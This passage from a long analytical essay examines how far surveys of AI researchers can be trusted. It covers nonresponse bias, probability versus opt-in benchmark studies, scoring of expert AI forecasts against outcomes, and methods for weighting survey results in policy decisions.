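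Between the two studies, the telephone survey's response rate fell from 35.6% to 15.3%, almost exactly ESPAI's rate. The survey's average error grew by 1.0 point, a change that chance could explain. MacInnis and Krosnick conclude that falling response rates do not inevitably increase bias. This is encouraging for ESPAI, but the comparison covered only a few demographic characteristics, such as age and region. It shows that a 15% response rate can produce a sample with a sensible mix of people, and AI Impacts found such a mix when it looked up its respondents' careers.

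The most recent large test is the Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023). Pew surveyed 29,937 adults in the summer of 2021, about 5,000 from each of three random panels and three opt-in sources, and weighted all six samples the same way. The opt-in samples did worst on particular groups, such as adults under 30, for whom their estimates were off by an average of 11.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the random panels.

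| Study | Fieldwork | Benchmarks | Error of random samples | Error of opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeager and colleagues | 2004–05 | 13 | 2.9 and 3.4 points | 4.5 to 6.6 points |
| MacInnis and Krosnick (root mean squared error) | 2012 | 30 | 4.9 points | 6.4 to 9.4 points |
| Pew Research Center | 2021 | 28 | 2.3 to 3.0 points | 5.0 to 6.4 points |

A single study could have picked unusually bad opt-in firms. *A Review of Conceptual Approaches and Empirical Evidence on Probability and Nonprobability* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2020) lists 25 studies that compared both kinds of sample with benchmarks. In 17 of them, the probability samples were more accurate on simple percentages. The studies are not fully independent, since Jon Krosnick co-wrote five of the 17 as well as the review. Without those five, the count is 12 out of 20. Most of the other eight studies found mixed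 results, with each type of sample more accurate on some questions.

### Two large vaccine surveys and a small one

In the spring of 2021, American officials needed to know how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine and how many were reluctant to get one. Two large surveys provided weekly estimates. One, run by Carnegie Mellon University researchers with Facebook, invited a random sample of Facebook users every day and received about 250,000 responses a week. The other, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, received about 75,000. A third survey, by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents at a time, drawn from a panel that Ipsos had recruited at random.

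*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared all three surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of actual doses. By May 2021 the Facebook survey was 17 points too high and the Census survey 14 points too high, while the Axios–Ipsos figures stayed close to the official ones. The usual formula gives the Facebook survey a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so its actual error was about 85 times that margin. The Axios–Ipsos margin was about 3 points, which was consistent with its actual error.

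The size of the error shows how little information the Facebook survey held about national uptake. For a share near 60%, the standard deviation of the answers is 0.49, so an error of 0.17 means an effective sample size of

(0.49 / 0.17)² ≈ 8

A survey with a quarter of a million responses a week was about as accurate as a random sample of eight people. Bradley and colleagues also put its effective sample size below 10, using the data defect correlation, a measure devised by team member Xiao-Li Meng.

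Both large surveys began with a random draw, although the case is often cited as a warning about opt-in samples. The problem was that few people responded, about 1% of those Facebook invited and 6% to 8% of those the Census Bureau invited. The Census survey, unlike the Facebook one, weighted its answers by education and race, but it was still off by 14 points. This is more worrying for AI surveys than a flaw in opt-in samples would be, because the UCL team also drew names at random and analysed answers from 4.3% of them.

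About half of the Axios–Ipsos panel members answered each survey, but that figure overstates participation because it leaves out everyone who had refused to join. In MacInnis and Krosnick's test of a similar panel, about half of the members answered, but counting earlier refusals brought the response rate down to 2.0%. Such panels have an advantage that response rates don't measure. People join before they know what any particular survey will be about, so their opinion of vaccines is less likely to affect whether they answer a survey on vaccines.

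The Facebook survey's operators replied in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that it overstated uptake, but say they built it to spot local outbreaks and follow trends, which requires many answers from every area. They also tested how well it ranked the 50 states by vaccination rate. On 27 March 2021, when the ranking was poor, an ordinary random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By the summer the ranking was much better, and a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to match it. The survey could therefore be equivalent to a random sample of eight people for estimating uptake but thousands for ranking states.

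The defence is weaker for the size of a trend than for its direction. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys made vaccine uptake appear to rise faster than it did. This can happen even if people's readiness to answer never changes. If vaccinated people are always twice as likely to take part, a true uptake of 10% shows up as 18%, and a true uptake of 60% as 75%, so a rise of 50 points looks like a rise of 57. The operators measured how often the survey and the official count moved in the same direction, and a survey can do well on that test while exaggerating the size of the change. ESPAI is better evidence that concern fell between 2022 and 2023 than that it fell by exactly 10 points.

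### The election forecast from games consoles

The best-known success for a badly unrepresentative sample came from the 2012 US presidential election. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) surveyed Xbox players over the last 45 days of the campaign, collecting 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and 65% of the players were under 30, compared with 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

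Wang and colleagues then applied multilevel regression with post-stratification, which estimates opinion in small cells and weights each estimate by the cell's share of voters. They divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and their vote in 2008, which produced 176,256 cells. They estimated the size of each cell from interviews with 101,638 people leaving polling stations in 2008. On the day before the election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the median error was 1.8 points.

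Defenders of opt-in polls argue that random sampling has lost much of its advantage. By one measure, the response rate of American telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, so the people who answer are no longer a random selection. Opt-in polls are also faster and cheaper.

Cornesse and colleagues object that Wang and colleagues made their adjustment after the election result was known, when it is easier to settle on a model that works. Wang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by using only 2008 data for the cells, so they could have run the same calculation during the campaign. But they might have reported a different model if this one had predicted the result poorly.

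For AI surveys, the data available for adjustment matter more than the timing. The Xbox team knew how each person had voted four years earlier, which is about the best predictor of a vote, and how the whole electorate had voted. A comparable adjustment to ESPAI would need each researcher's earlier opinion on AI risk and the distribution of that opinion across the field, but that distribution is what the survey is meant to measure.

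### Whether random sampling still deserves its reputation

In Pew's results, all three random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point, and the third was 3 points too high. People who agree to join a survey panel tend to vote more than others, and Pew's weighting did not remove the difference even though it adjusted for volunteering and voter registration.

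Other researchers have found some opt-in samples to be fairly accurate on political questions. For *Re-Examining the Validity of Different Survey Modes for Measuring Public Opinion*, Ansolabehere and Schaffner (2011) ran nearly identical questionnaires in 2010 on an opt-in internet panel, by telephone and by post. Cornesse and colleagues count this study among the eight in which the random samples were not more accurate.

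Researchers still disagree about whether probability samples are more accurate than opt-in samples, and many of them have a financial interest in the answer. Dutwin (2025), who runs a random panel at the research organisation NORC, writes that opt-in estimates often match national benchmarks but become less stable for smaller groups. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds of survey, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that a random sample no longer signals accuracy. The benchmark studies don't support a conclusion that strong, since random samples did better on average in all three large tests. But Enns and Marshall have a point that the type of sample isn't enough to judge a survey's accuracy. A careful reader would compare the survey's figures with known facts, whichever kind of sample it used.

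### What the polling profession says about margins of error

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is the main professional body for pollsters in the United States. Its *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (2010) told researchers to avoid calling volunteer panels representative and described a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample as "misleading". The pollster Gary Langer was still quoting those passages at AAPOR's conference in May 2026 (Langer, 2026).

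AAPOR's later documents are less strict about opt-in samples. A task force (AAPOR, 2013) concluded that these samples had often done well in election polling but that the evidence in other fields was less clear. Some pollsters had by then begun to publish a "credibility interval" for opt-in polls, a range within which the true figure probably lies if the pollster's statistical model is right. In *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012), AAPOR warned readers not to confuse this interval with a margin of sampling error.

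Guidance from AAPOR (2016) lists four common ways to state the precision of an opt-in estimate: the credibility interval, the ordinary margin-of-error formula, resampling, and Taylor series linearisation. Resampling draws many new samples from the survey's own respondents and measures how much the result varies. Taylor series linearisation is an algebraic approximation that allows for weighting. Pollsters who use any of these methods should explain the model behind the figure and its assumptions. None of the methods can detect that the respondents are unrepresentative, because they all start from the answers collected.

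At least 109 of the 272 members of the University of Queensland's Delphi panel came through a public form or professional networks, so the panel was not a random sample. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 5.9 points for a share near 50%, but it assumes random sampling. Explaining how the organisers found the panel is more informative than reporting that margin.

ESPAI and the UCL survey are harder to classify. OPRE (2024), a brief from the research office of the US Administration for Children and Families, points out that coverage error is not well defined for an opt-in sample, because there is no list to compare the sample with. Both AI surveys have a list, so a reader can say who was missing from it and what share of the people on it replied. A margin of error for either survey is acceptable if the response rate and the assumption about nonrespondents appear next to it. AAPOR's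 current *Code of Ethics* (2026) commits members to that kind of transparency in how they design, analyse and report their work.

### Two comparisons about AI

Most benchmarks so far concern smoking, housing or voting. Two pairs of surveys come closer to AI, but neither pair cleanly compares the two sampling methods.

In February 2024 the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey estimated that 5.4% of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services. In a McKinsey survey from the same weeks, 72% of respondents said that their organisations had adopted AI. It would be easy to blame the 67-point gap on sampling, since the Census Bureau surveys a random sample of about 1.2 million firms and the consulting firm questioned 1,363 people who had agreed to take part. But the surveys differed in nearly everything else:

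| | Census Bureau | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Businesses with employees in the United States, most of them small | Participants around the world, many from large companies |
| What each answer counts as | One firm | One person, weighted by their country's share of world output |
| Question | Whether the business had used AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks | Whether the organisation had adopted AI in at least one business function |

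The question alone could account for much of the difference. Suppose a large company has ten functions, such as marketing and accounting, and each has a 12% chance of using AI, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 72%

A corner shop with one function would have a 12% chance. The two surveys would then give very different figures even if every answer were true and both samples were perfect. An official who is planning support for small firms should use the Census figure. The McKinsey figure is a better guide to whether large companies have begun to experiment with AI, though not to how much they use it.

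The Pew Research Center published a more careful comparison in 2025. In the second half of 2024, it asked many of the same questions about AI to 5,410 adults from its own random panel and to 1,013 experts. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 and inviting those who lived in the United States. It says the expert results describe only the experts who answered. Pew reported that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

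The expert majority is fragile. By the same division as for ESPAI's majorities, it disappears if optimistic experts were 56 / 44 = 1.3 times as likely to answer as the rest. The gap between experts and the public is another matter. To bring the experts down to 17%, optimists would have to have been

(56 / 44) / (17 / 83) = 6.2 times

as likely to answer. Nothing in the benchmark studies suggests an effect that large. Pew's design therefore supports the statement that AI conference authors are much more optimistic than the public, and supports the exact figure of 56% much less well.

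### What carries over to surveys of professionals

A survey that invites everyone on a full list and hears from 15% of them falls between the probability and opt-in samples that Pew and others compared. The organisers decided who could take part, as in a probability sample, but each person then chose whether to respond, as in an opt-in sample, and the organisers can't predict that choice. Cornesse and colleagues note that inferences from opt-in samples rest on untestable assumptions. Because 85% of the people on its list didn't respond, ESPAI's results also rest on such an assumption, although it concerns a smaller and better-described group of people.

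Surveys of AI professionals probably avoid some of the error found in opt-in samples. Pew traces much of that error to bogus respondents who say yes to almost anything, and they are likely to be rare in a survey that emails named authors a private link. On that count, a professional survey with a proper list should have less error than the 5 or 6 points typical of a commercial opt-in panel.

A different problem carries over all too well. The average errors in the large tests come mostly from questions such as how many bedrooms a home has, and a person's bedrooms have little to do with their willingness to answer a survey. An opinion about AI risk could have a lot to do with willingness to answer a survey about AI. The nearest parallels in the benchmark studies are turnout and vaccination, where the people who took the subject seriously were also readier to respond. The same formula that gave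 ESPAI's sensitivity analysis turns those errors into a ratio, taking turnout as two-thirds and true vaccine uptake as somewhere between 50% and 60%:

| Survey | Overstatement | How much likelier voters or vaccinated people were to be in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's three random panels, turnout | 8 to 9 points | About 1.5 times |
| Census Household Pulse, vaccination | 14 points | 1.8 to 1.9 times |
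| Facebook survey, vaccination | 17 points | 2.0 to 2.2 times |

These ratios remained after weighting. They also include other errors, such as people falsely saying that they had voted, so the effect of willingness alone may be smaller. Still, the 1.5 that one participant in the ESPAI debate took as a plausible limit is in line with the turnout results from three well-run panels. All three ratios are above 1.4, the level that would push the share of respondents giving at least a 5% chance of disaster below half. AI Impacts took precautions that might lower the ratio for ESPAI, including a neutral invitation and a $50 payment.

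Nobody has measured the error of any survey of AI experts' attitudes, and a benchmark for private opinions may never exist. AI Impacts could come close to one with public records. Thousands of people, many of them researchers, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments or the statement on extinction risk, and their names are online. ESPAI emailed its invitations to named authors, so AI Impacts could count how many of the people it reached had signed, and how many of those replied. If 300 of the 18,459 people reached had signed and 70 of them replied, their response rate would be 23%, compared with 15% for everyone else. Signatories would then have been about 1.6 times as likely to take part.

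Signatories are more committed than most people who worry about AI, so the ratio for the whole worried group would probably be no higher than theirs. A ratio near 1 for signatories would be strong evidence that concern about AI did not determine who answered. The check needs no new questions or respondents, and the team could publish the totals without revealing who replied.

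## Testing forecasts against what happened

AI researchers' forecasts, unlike their opinions, can eventually be checked against what happens. Better sampling can't replace this check. If every AI researcher answered ESPAI carefully and honestly, the survey would measure exactly what the profession expected of AI, but those expectations could still be wrong.

### How to score a forecast

Anyone can score a forecast that gives an event, a date and a probability, as long as an outsider could tell whether the event has happened. The first step is to list every such forecast in the survey, including the dull ones, because people tend to remember only spectacular hits and misses. The next is to record what happened in each case and, for a miss, whether the forecast was too early or too late.

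The usual measure for a single probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that carry a $1 million reward each. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The most confident quarter gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The median expert therefore scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16, the most confident quarter 0.04 or less, and the least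 confident quarter 0.49 or more. One question isn't enough to identify the best forecasters, since someone who says 81% to everything does well whenever the answer is yes, so a useful score averages many questions.

The Brier score also doesn't show the direction of the misses. Ten misses on the same side suggest a bias, which a reader can allow for, while ten split evenly between the two sides look like noise.

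There is a trap in checking too soon. Three years after a survey, a milestone forecast for 2045 can only have arrived early or not arrived yet, so a tally of "wrong" dates will contain nothing but early arrivals. The remedy is to ask what chance the forecast gave the milestone of arriving by now. If m is the number of years until the forecast reaches 50%, and the milestone is equally likely to arrive in each year that it has not arrived already, then

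chance of arrival within t years = 1 − 0.5^(t/m)

This rough rule fits ESPAI's best-known forecast well. Respondents in 2023 gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 24 years. From that, the rule implies an 11% chance within four years, close to the survey's own figure of 10%.

### ESPAI's milestones after three years

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked when 39 specific tasks would be feasible, and received about 250 estimates for each. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in less than a year if it chose to. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting curves to people's answers and combining them both involve judgement. The dates by which tasks are forecast to have a 50% chance of being feasible therefore depend partly on the analysis, and a miss of a year or two is little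 evidence of poor forecasting.

| Milestone, close to its wording in the survey | Year of 50% chance | Implied chance by late 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments from a set of specifications, without more human input | 2028 | 34% | Met, early |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference, without more human input | 2035 | 16% | Probably met, early |
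| Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2033 at the latest | At least 19% | Met, early |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, including generating the theorems | 2045 | 9% | Proving met, early; generating unclear |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without more human input | 2050 | 7% | Met early, except perhaps for the last condition |
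| Write a novel or story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | About 2030 | 26% | Still open |

The implied chances for the first five rows add up to about 0.85, so respondents expected roughly one of the five to have arrived by now. At least two have on a strict reading, and all five have on a generous one. In every miss, respondents expected slower progress than occurred.

The payment site is the easiest milestone to accept as met. By May 2026 an Anthropic model succeeded four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, and connecting a simple shop to an existing payment service is a task of roughly that size. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the company's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best student scored 90.

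The evidence on whether AI can replicate a paper is indirect. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, the best AI score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. But those problems come with working code to improve, while a replication may start from only the published paper. A careful scorer would mark this forecast "probable" and look for a direct test.

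Whether the two mathematical milestones have been met depends on their exact wording. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found with the company's model, Claude. A day later the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had guided the approach for much of the way. LEAP's question allowed for AI that "substantially" assists, so the proof settles it. ESPAI's question required an AI that works "without more input from humans", so this proof alone does not. That milestone is still very probably feasible, since *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during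 a wave of AI results. But people had already posed those problems, and the milestone on publishable theorems also required the AI to come up with the theorems.

Respondents got the order of events wrong as well as the dates. Grace and colleagues note that they expected a bestselling novel 20 years before major mathematics, though by the dates in the table the gap is 15 years for publishable theorems and 20 for a long-standing problem. Major mathematics has arrived, and the novel is still an open question. Anyone who had used the survey to decide which professions to prepare first would have started with novelists and assumed that mathematicians had two decades. The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys may help explain the error. Among respondents who saw fixed probabilities, the expected date of the bestseller came about six years closer, while the date for publishable theorems did not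 move. ChatGPT had appeared between the two surveys, so respondents seem to have adjusted to the fluent writing they had just seen.

These six rows are not a fair sample of the 39 tasks, all of which a complete score would cover. Three are mathematics tasks, and a single burst of progress in mathematics let AI do several tasks earlier than forecast, so the three count as fewer than three independent tests. The pattern may be different for physical tasks. Respondents forecast that AI would be able to install the wiring in a new home in 2040, and nothing yet suggests that this date was too late.

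The 2016 survey shows why such scores need updating. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked its forecasts in 2023, using the dates by which experts had given each milestone a 50% chance. Six dates were too early and six too late, as well-calibrated forecasts should be. Only one milestone fell outside the respondents' 90% range, beating humans at the video game Angry Birds, which they had expected AI to have done by then. Levermore (2023) scored the same survey and judged that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. But the 2016 respondents had also predicted 2051 for the Putnam math competition and 2066 for publishable theorems, and these dates, which could not be counted as misses in 2023, now look much too late.

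### The panel that keeps its own record

Each ESPAI survey has new respondents, so nobody can tell which of them have been right before. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people every month for LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public many of the same questions.

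LEAP's panellists give probabilities or a range of values for events that the institute can later check, and explain their reasoning in writing. In the second wave, 277 experts, 82% of the panel, took part. That rate excludes people who declined to join, and the institute chose whom to ask, so LEAP is weak evidence of what share of the profession holds a given view. But it can eventually show whose forecasts deserve attention.

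The panel's early record has tended to underestimate AI capabilities. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected five years later.

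A reader of that report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The median forecast of 14% therefore meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. Before that, the best four models had each solved one. The forecast was much too low, although a difference of three problems is weak evidence about the pace of AI in general. The top quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

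Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports something similar in the next spring's survey. Panellists forecast AI's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that AI completes with 80% success. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the expected gain had come in 18 days.

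The same update, published in June 2026, gives the panel's forecast for AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional in the top 10%, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

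"Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore too strong a summary. The chance of agreement by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

and it reaches 50% only when the conditional chance is 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%, which falls around 2057. (Combining medians like this is approximate, since different people may hold the middle position on each question.) The question also asks about the panel's own future vote, the design that caused the earlier dispute over its wording.

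The panel has raised its estimate of AI's impact. In 2025 and again in 2026, it rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One revision proves little, but if forecasters use all the information they have, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A panel that keeps finding AI ahead of its forecasts and keeps revising the same way is adjusting too slowly, and a reader could reasonably assume earlier dates than it gives. The spring answers came before the Riemann proof, so the next round will be a good test of whether the upward revisions continue.

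### Forecasts for 2025

A very different group did better on a similar exercise. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people who took a survey by the website AI Digest, which found most of them through social media and its newsletter. The group was a poor sample of the profession. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. In ESPAI, 38% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

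| Forecast for the end of 2025 | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
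| Combined annual rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It put revenue at about half the true figure and public concern at three times the true figure. Part of the success on benchmarks came from timing. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 forecasters answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

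The survey's out-of-date starting figure does not explain why forecasters underestimated revenue. Revenue grew 4.8 times, but Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, the usual assumption that revenue doubles or triples each year would have led to a forecast of $19.2 billion at most.

The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is

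(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26

which is slightly worse than answering 50% each time, because the low figure for weapons cost more than the other two earned.

Other contests mostly show the same tendency to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released a paper checking some of the shorter-term forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in the 2022 tournament, which produced the extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran from 2021. Forecasters underestimated progress on hard benchmarks in both the first contest and the follow-up for 2023, and AI experts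 underestimated it by more than the forecasters did.

A good sample of the profession doesn't guarantee a good forecast. LEAP's carefully chosen experts gave forecasts for coding that were far too low, while an alarmed and mostly junior group of newsletter readers came close on most benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect, because the questions and years differed and the newsletter readers may have been following the benchmarks more closely. Still, the results are a reason not to treat seniority as evidence of forecasting skill.

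### What 76% of AAAI respondents can tell us about scaling

The AAAI survey published in 2025 contains one of the most quoted sceptical findings about AI: 76% of its 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Nonresponse is not the main worry, because people with this view would have to have been about 3.2 times (76 / 24) as likely to answer as everyone else for only half of AAAI members to hold it. A clear majority of members probably did.

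The finding gives no date by which to check whether the 76% were right, and it leaves "current methods" open to interpretation. Since 2024, companies have trained models to reason at length before they answer, which one researcher may call scaling and another a new method. If AGI arrived in 2030, the 76% and the other 24% could still disagree about whether it had needed new ideas, and no score would show which group was right.

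In the record described above, experts were more often too cautious than too bold about the next few years, which is a reason to discount the finding somewhat but not to reverse it. Benchmark scores have risen faster than experts expected, but the 76% may doubt that high scores add up to general intelligence. The finding also does not mean that AGI is far away, since a respondent could expect a new method next year. Policymakers who cite it as a reason to wait are adding a forecast that the respondents never gave.

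AAAI could make the question testable by asking how likely a named system is to do a defined set of jobs by 2030 using only training methods known in 2025, though respondents would find that harder to answer.

### Why extinction estimates have no score

Even if AI researchers predicted milestones in mathematics too late, that doesn't show that their 5% estimate for an extremely bad outcome is too low. One of several reasons is that there is no outcome to score. If a catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to score the forecasts. If humanity reaches 2100 without one, a forecaster who had said 5% would get a Brier score of 0.0025, and one who had said 0.38% would get 0.00001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one estimate is 13 times the other. Telling them apart would take dozens of similar worlds, since even a true risk of 5% needs 59 independent trials for a 95% chance of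 happening at least once.

Nobody has a forecasting record on the nearest equivalents either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls this the most important weakness of expert surveys, since experts who know AI systems well still "lack track records on AGI prediction specifically". Grace and colleagues add that subject experts have often forecast poorly in other fields, and that their own respondents disagreed so widely that many must be far from the truth. They also note that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. That is true when the errors cancel out, but the mathematical milestones show that they don't always.

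Forecasting a benchmark and estimating the risk of extinction also take different skills. A benchmark forecast extends a trend measured over years, while an extinction estimate requires judging whether people will keep control of machines more capable than themselves, how companies and governments will behave, and whether a disaster could be reversed. The 2025 forecasters did best on benchmarks and worse on money and public opinion, which depend on how people react.

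The most direct evidence on this point comes from Epoch AI, which found that forecasters who expected machines to do every task by 2030 scored about the same on their 2025 forecasts as those who expected it later, with a difference small enough to be due to chance. One year of benchmark results therefore could not show which group was right about the next decade, let alone about extinction.

Even a clear bias in forecasts of the speed of AI progress would have no obvious effect on the risk estimate, because ESPAI asked respondents to assume that the machines would exist when judging the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. A mistake about when the machines arrive could still matter indirectly, since faster progress leaves less time to make them safe. How much that should raise the 5% estimate is a matter of argument, and comparing milestone forecasts with outcomes can't settle it.

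Forecasters can at least make smaller claims that events will test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked LEAP for the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. If such an event happens in 2029, the panel will have a result on a question about harm. If none has happened by 2040, the forecasts will look worse, but the event could still happen in the remaining ten years. A version with a deadline of 2028 would give policymakers an answer much sooner. A series of such questions about progressively larger harms would provide the closest thing to a track record that estimates of catastrophe can have.

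## Setting the weight in a policy decision

Forecasts can be judged by their track record, but most survey results never get one, so officials have to decide how far to trust them by other means. They can check who was on the contact list, who replied and how the questions were worded. One check might add a few percentage points of uncertainty to a result, and another perhaps ten. To set the weight, an analyst can use these doubts to give the result a plausible range, combine it with other evidence, and work out whether the decision would change anywhere in the range that remains.

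### Giving the figure a range

The margin of error covers only chance. An analyst has to add a bias spread, which is a judgement about how far all the other errors together might have moved the result. It works like a standard deviation, so the real error should be larger than the spread about one time in three. Unrelated errors add up as squares:

total spread = √(p(1 − p) / n + bias spread²)

In ESPAI's 2023 round, 38% of 2,704 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The first term, from chance, is worth 0.93 points. With a bias spread of ten points, the total is

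√(0.93² + 10²) = 10.04 points

The 95% range extends 1.96 times that far on each side, from 18% to 58%. A simple random sample with the same total spread would need only

0.38 × 0.62 / 0.1004² ≈ 23 people

The survey therefore carries about as much weight as a perfectly random sample of 23 researchers. Almost none of the uncertainty comes from sampling chance, and even if a million researchers had answered, the equivalent random sample would still be smaller than 24.

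| Bias spread | 95% range for the 38% | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% to 44% | 239 people |
| 5 points | 28% to 48% | 91 people |
| 10 points | 18% to 58% | 23 people |
| 15 points | 9% to 67% | 10 people |

The result depends on the number in the first column, so the analyst should say where it came from. Five points roughly matches the view that worried researchers were between two-thirds and 1.5 times as likely to answer as their colleagues. The turnout and vaccination surveys missed their benchmarks by 8 to 17 points, which suggests a larger number. ESPAI's neutral invitation and its payments are reasons to go lower, but its list is missing engineers, which is a reason to go higher. Five points seems defensible for a claim about authors at the six venues, and ten for a claim about AI researchers in general.

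If the bias probably runs in one direction, the analyst should adjust the figure before putting a range around it. For example, if worried researchers were 1.2 times as likely to answer as others, the 38% would become 34%.

People tend to find more faults in results they dislike. Choosing the spread after reading the survey's methods but before reading its findings helps guard against this. So does having two colleagues choose it separately. If one says 5 and the other 15, they should discuss the difference before anyone quotes the survey.

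### Combining it with other evidence

The standard way to combine several estimates of the same quantity is inverse-variance weighting, which gives each estimate a weight of one divided by the square of its spread:

combined estimate = sum of (weight × estimate) / sum of weights

combined spread = 1 / √(sum of weights)

Suppose an AI conference had put ESPAI's question on its registration form, and 30% of 800 attendees had given at least a 10% chance. Nearly everyone answered, but they all attended one conference, so the analyst gives the result a total spread of 6 points. ESPAI's weight is 1/10² = 0.010 and the form's is 1/6² = 0.028. The combined estimate is

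(0.010 × 38 + 0.028 × 30) / 0.038 = 32%

with a spread of about 5 points, or a range of 22% to 42%. Pooling all 3,504 answers would have given 36%, because the larger survey would have dominated the result despite being the less trustworthy of the two.

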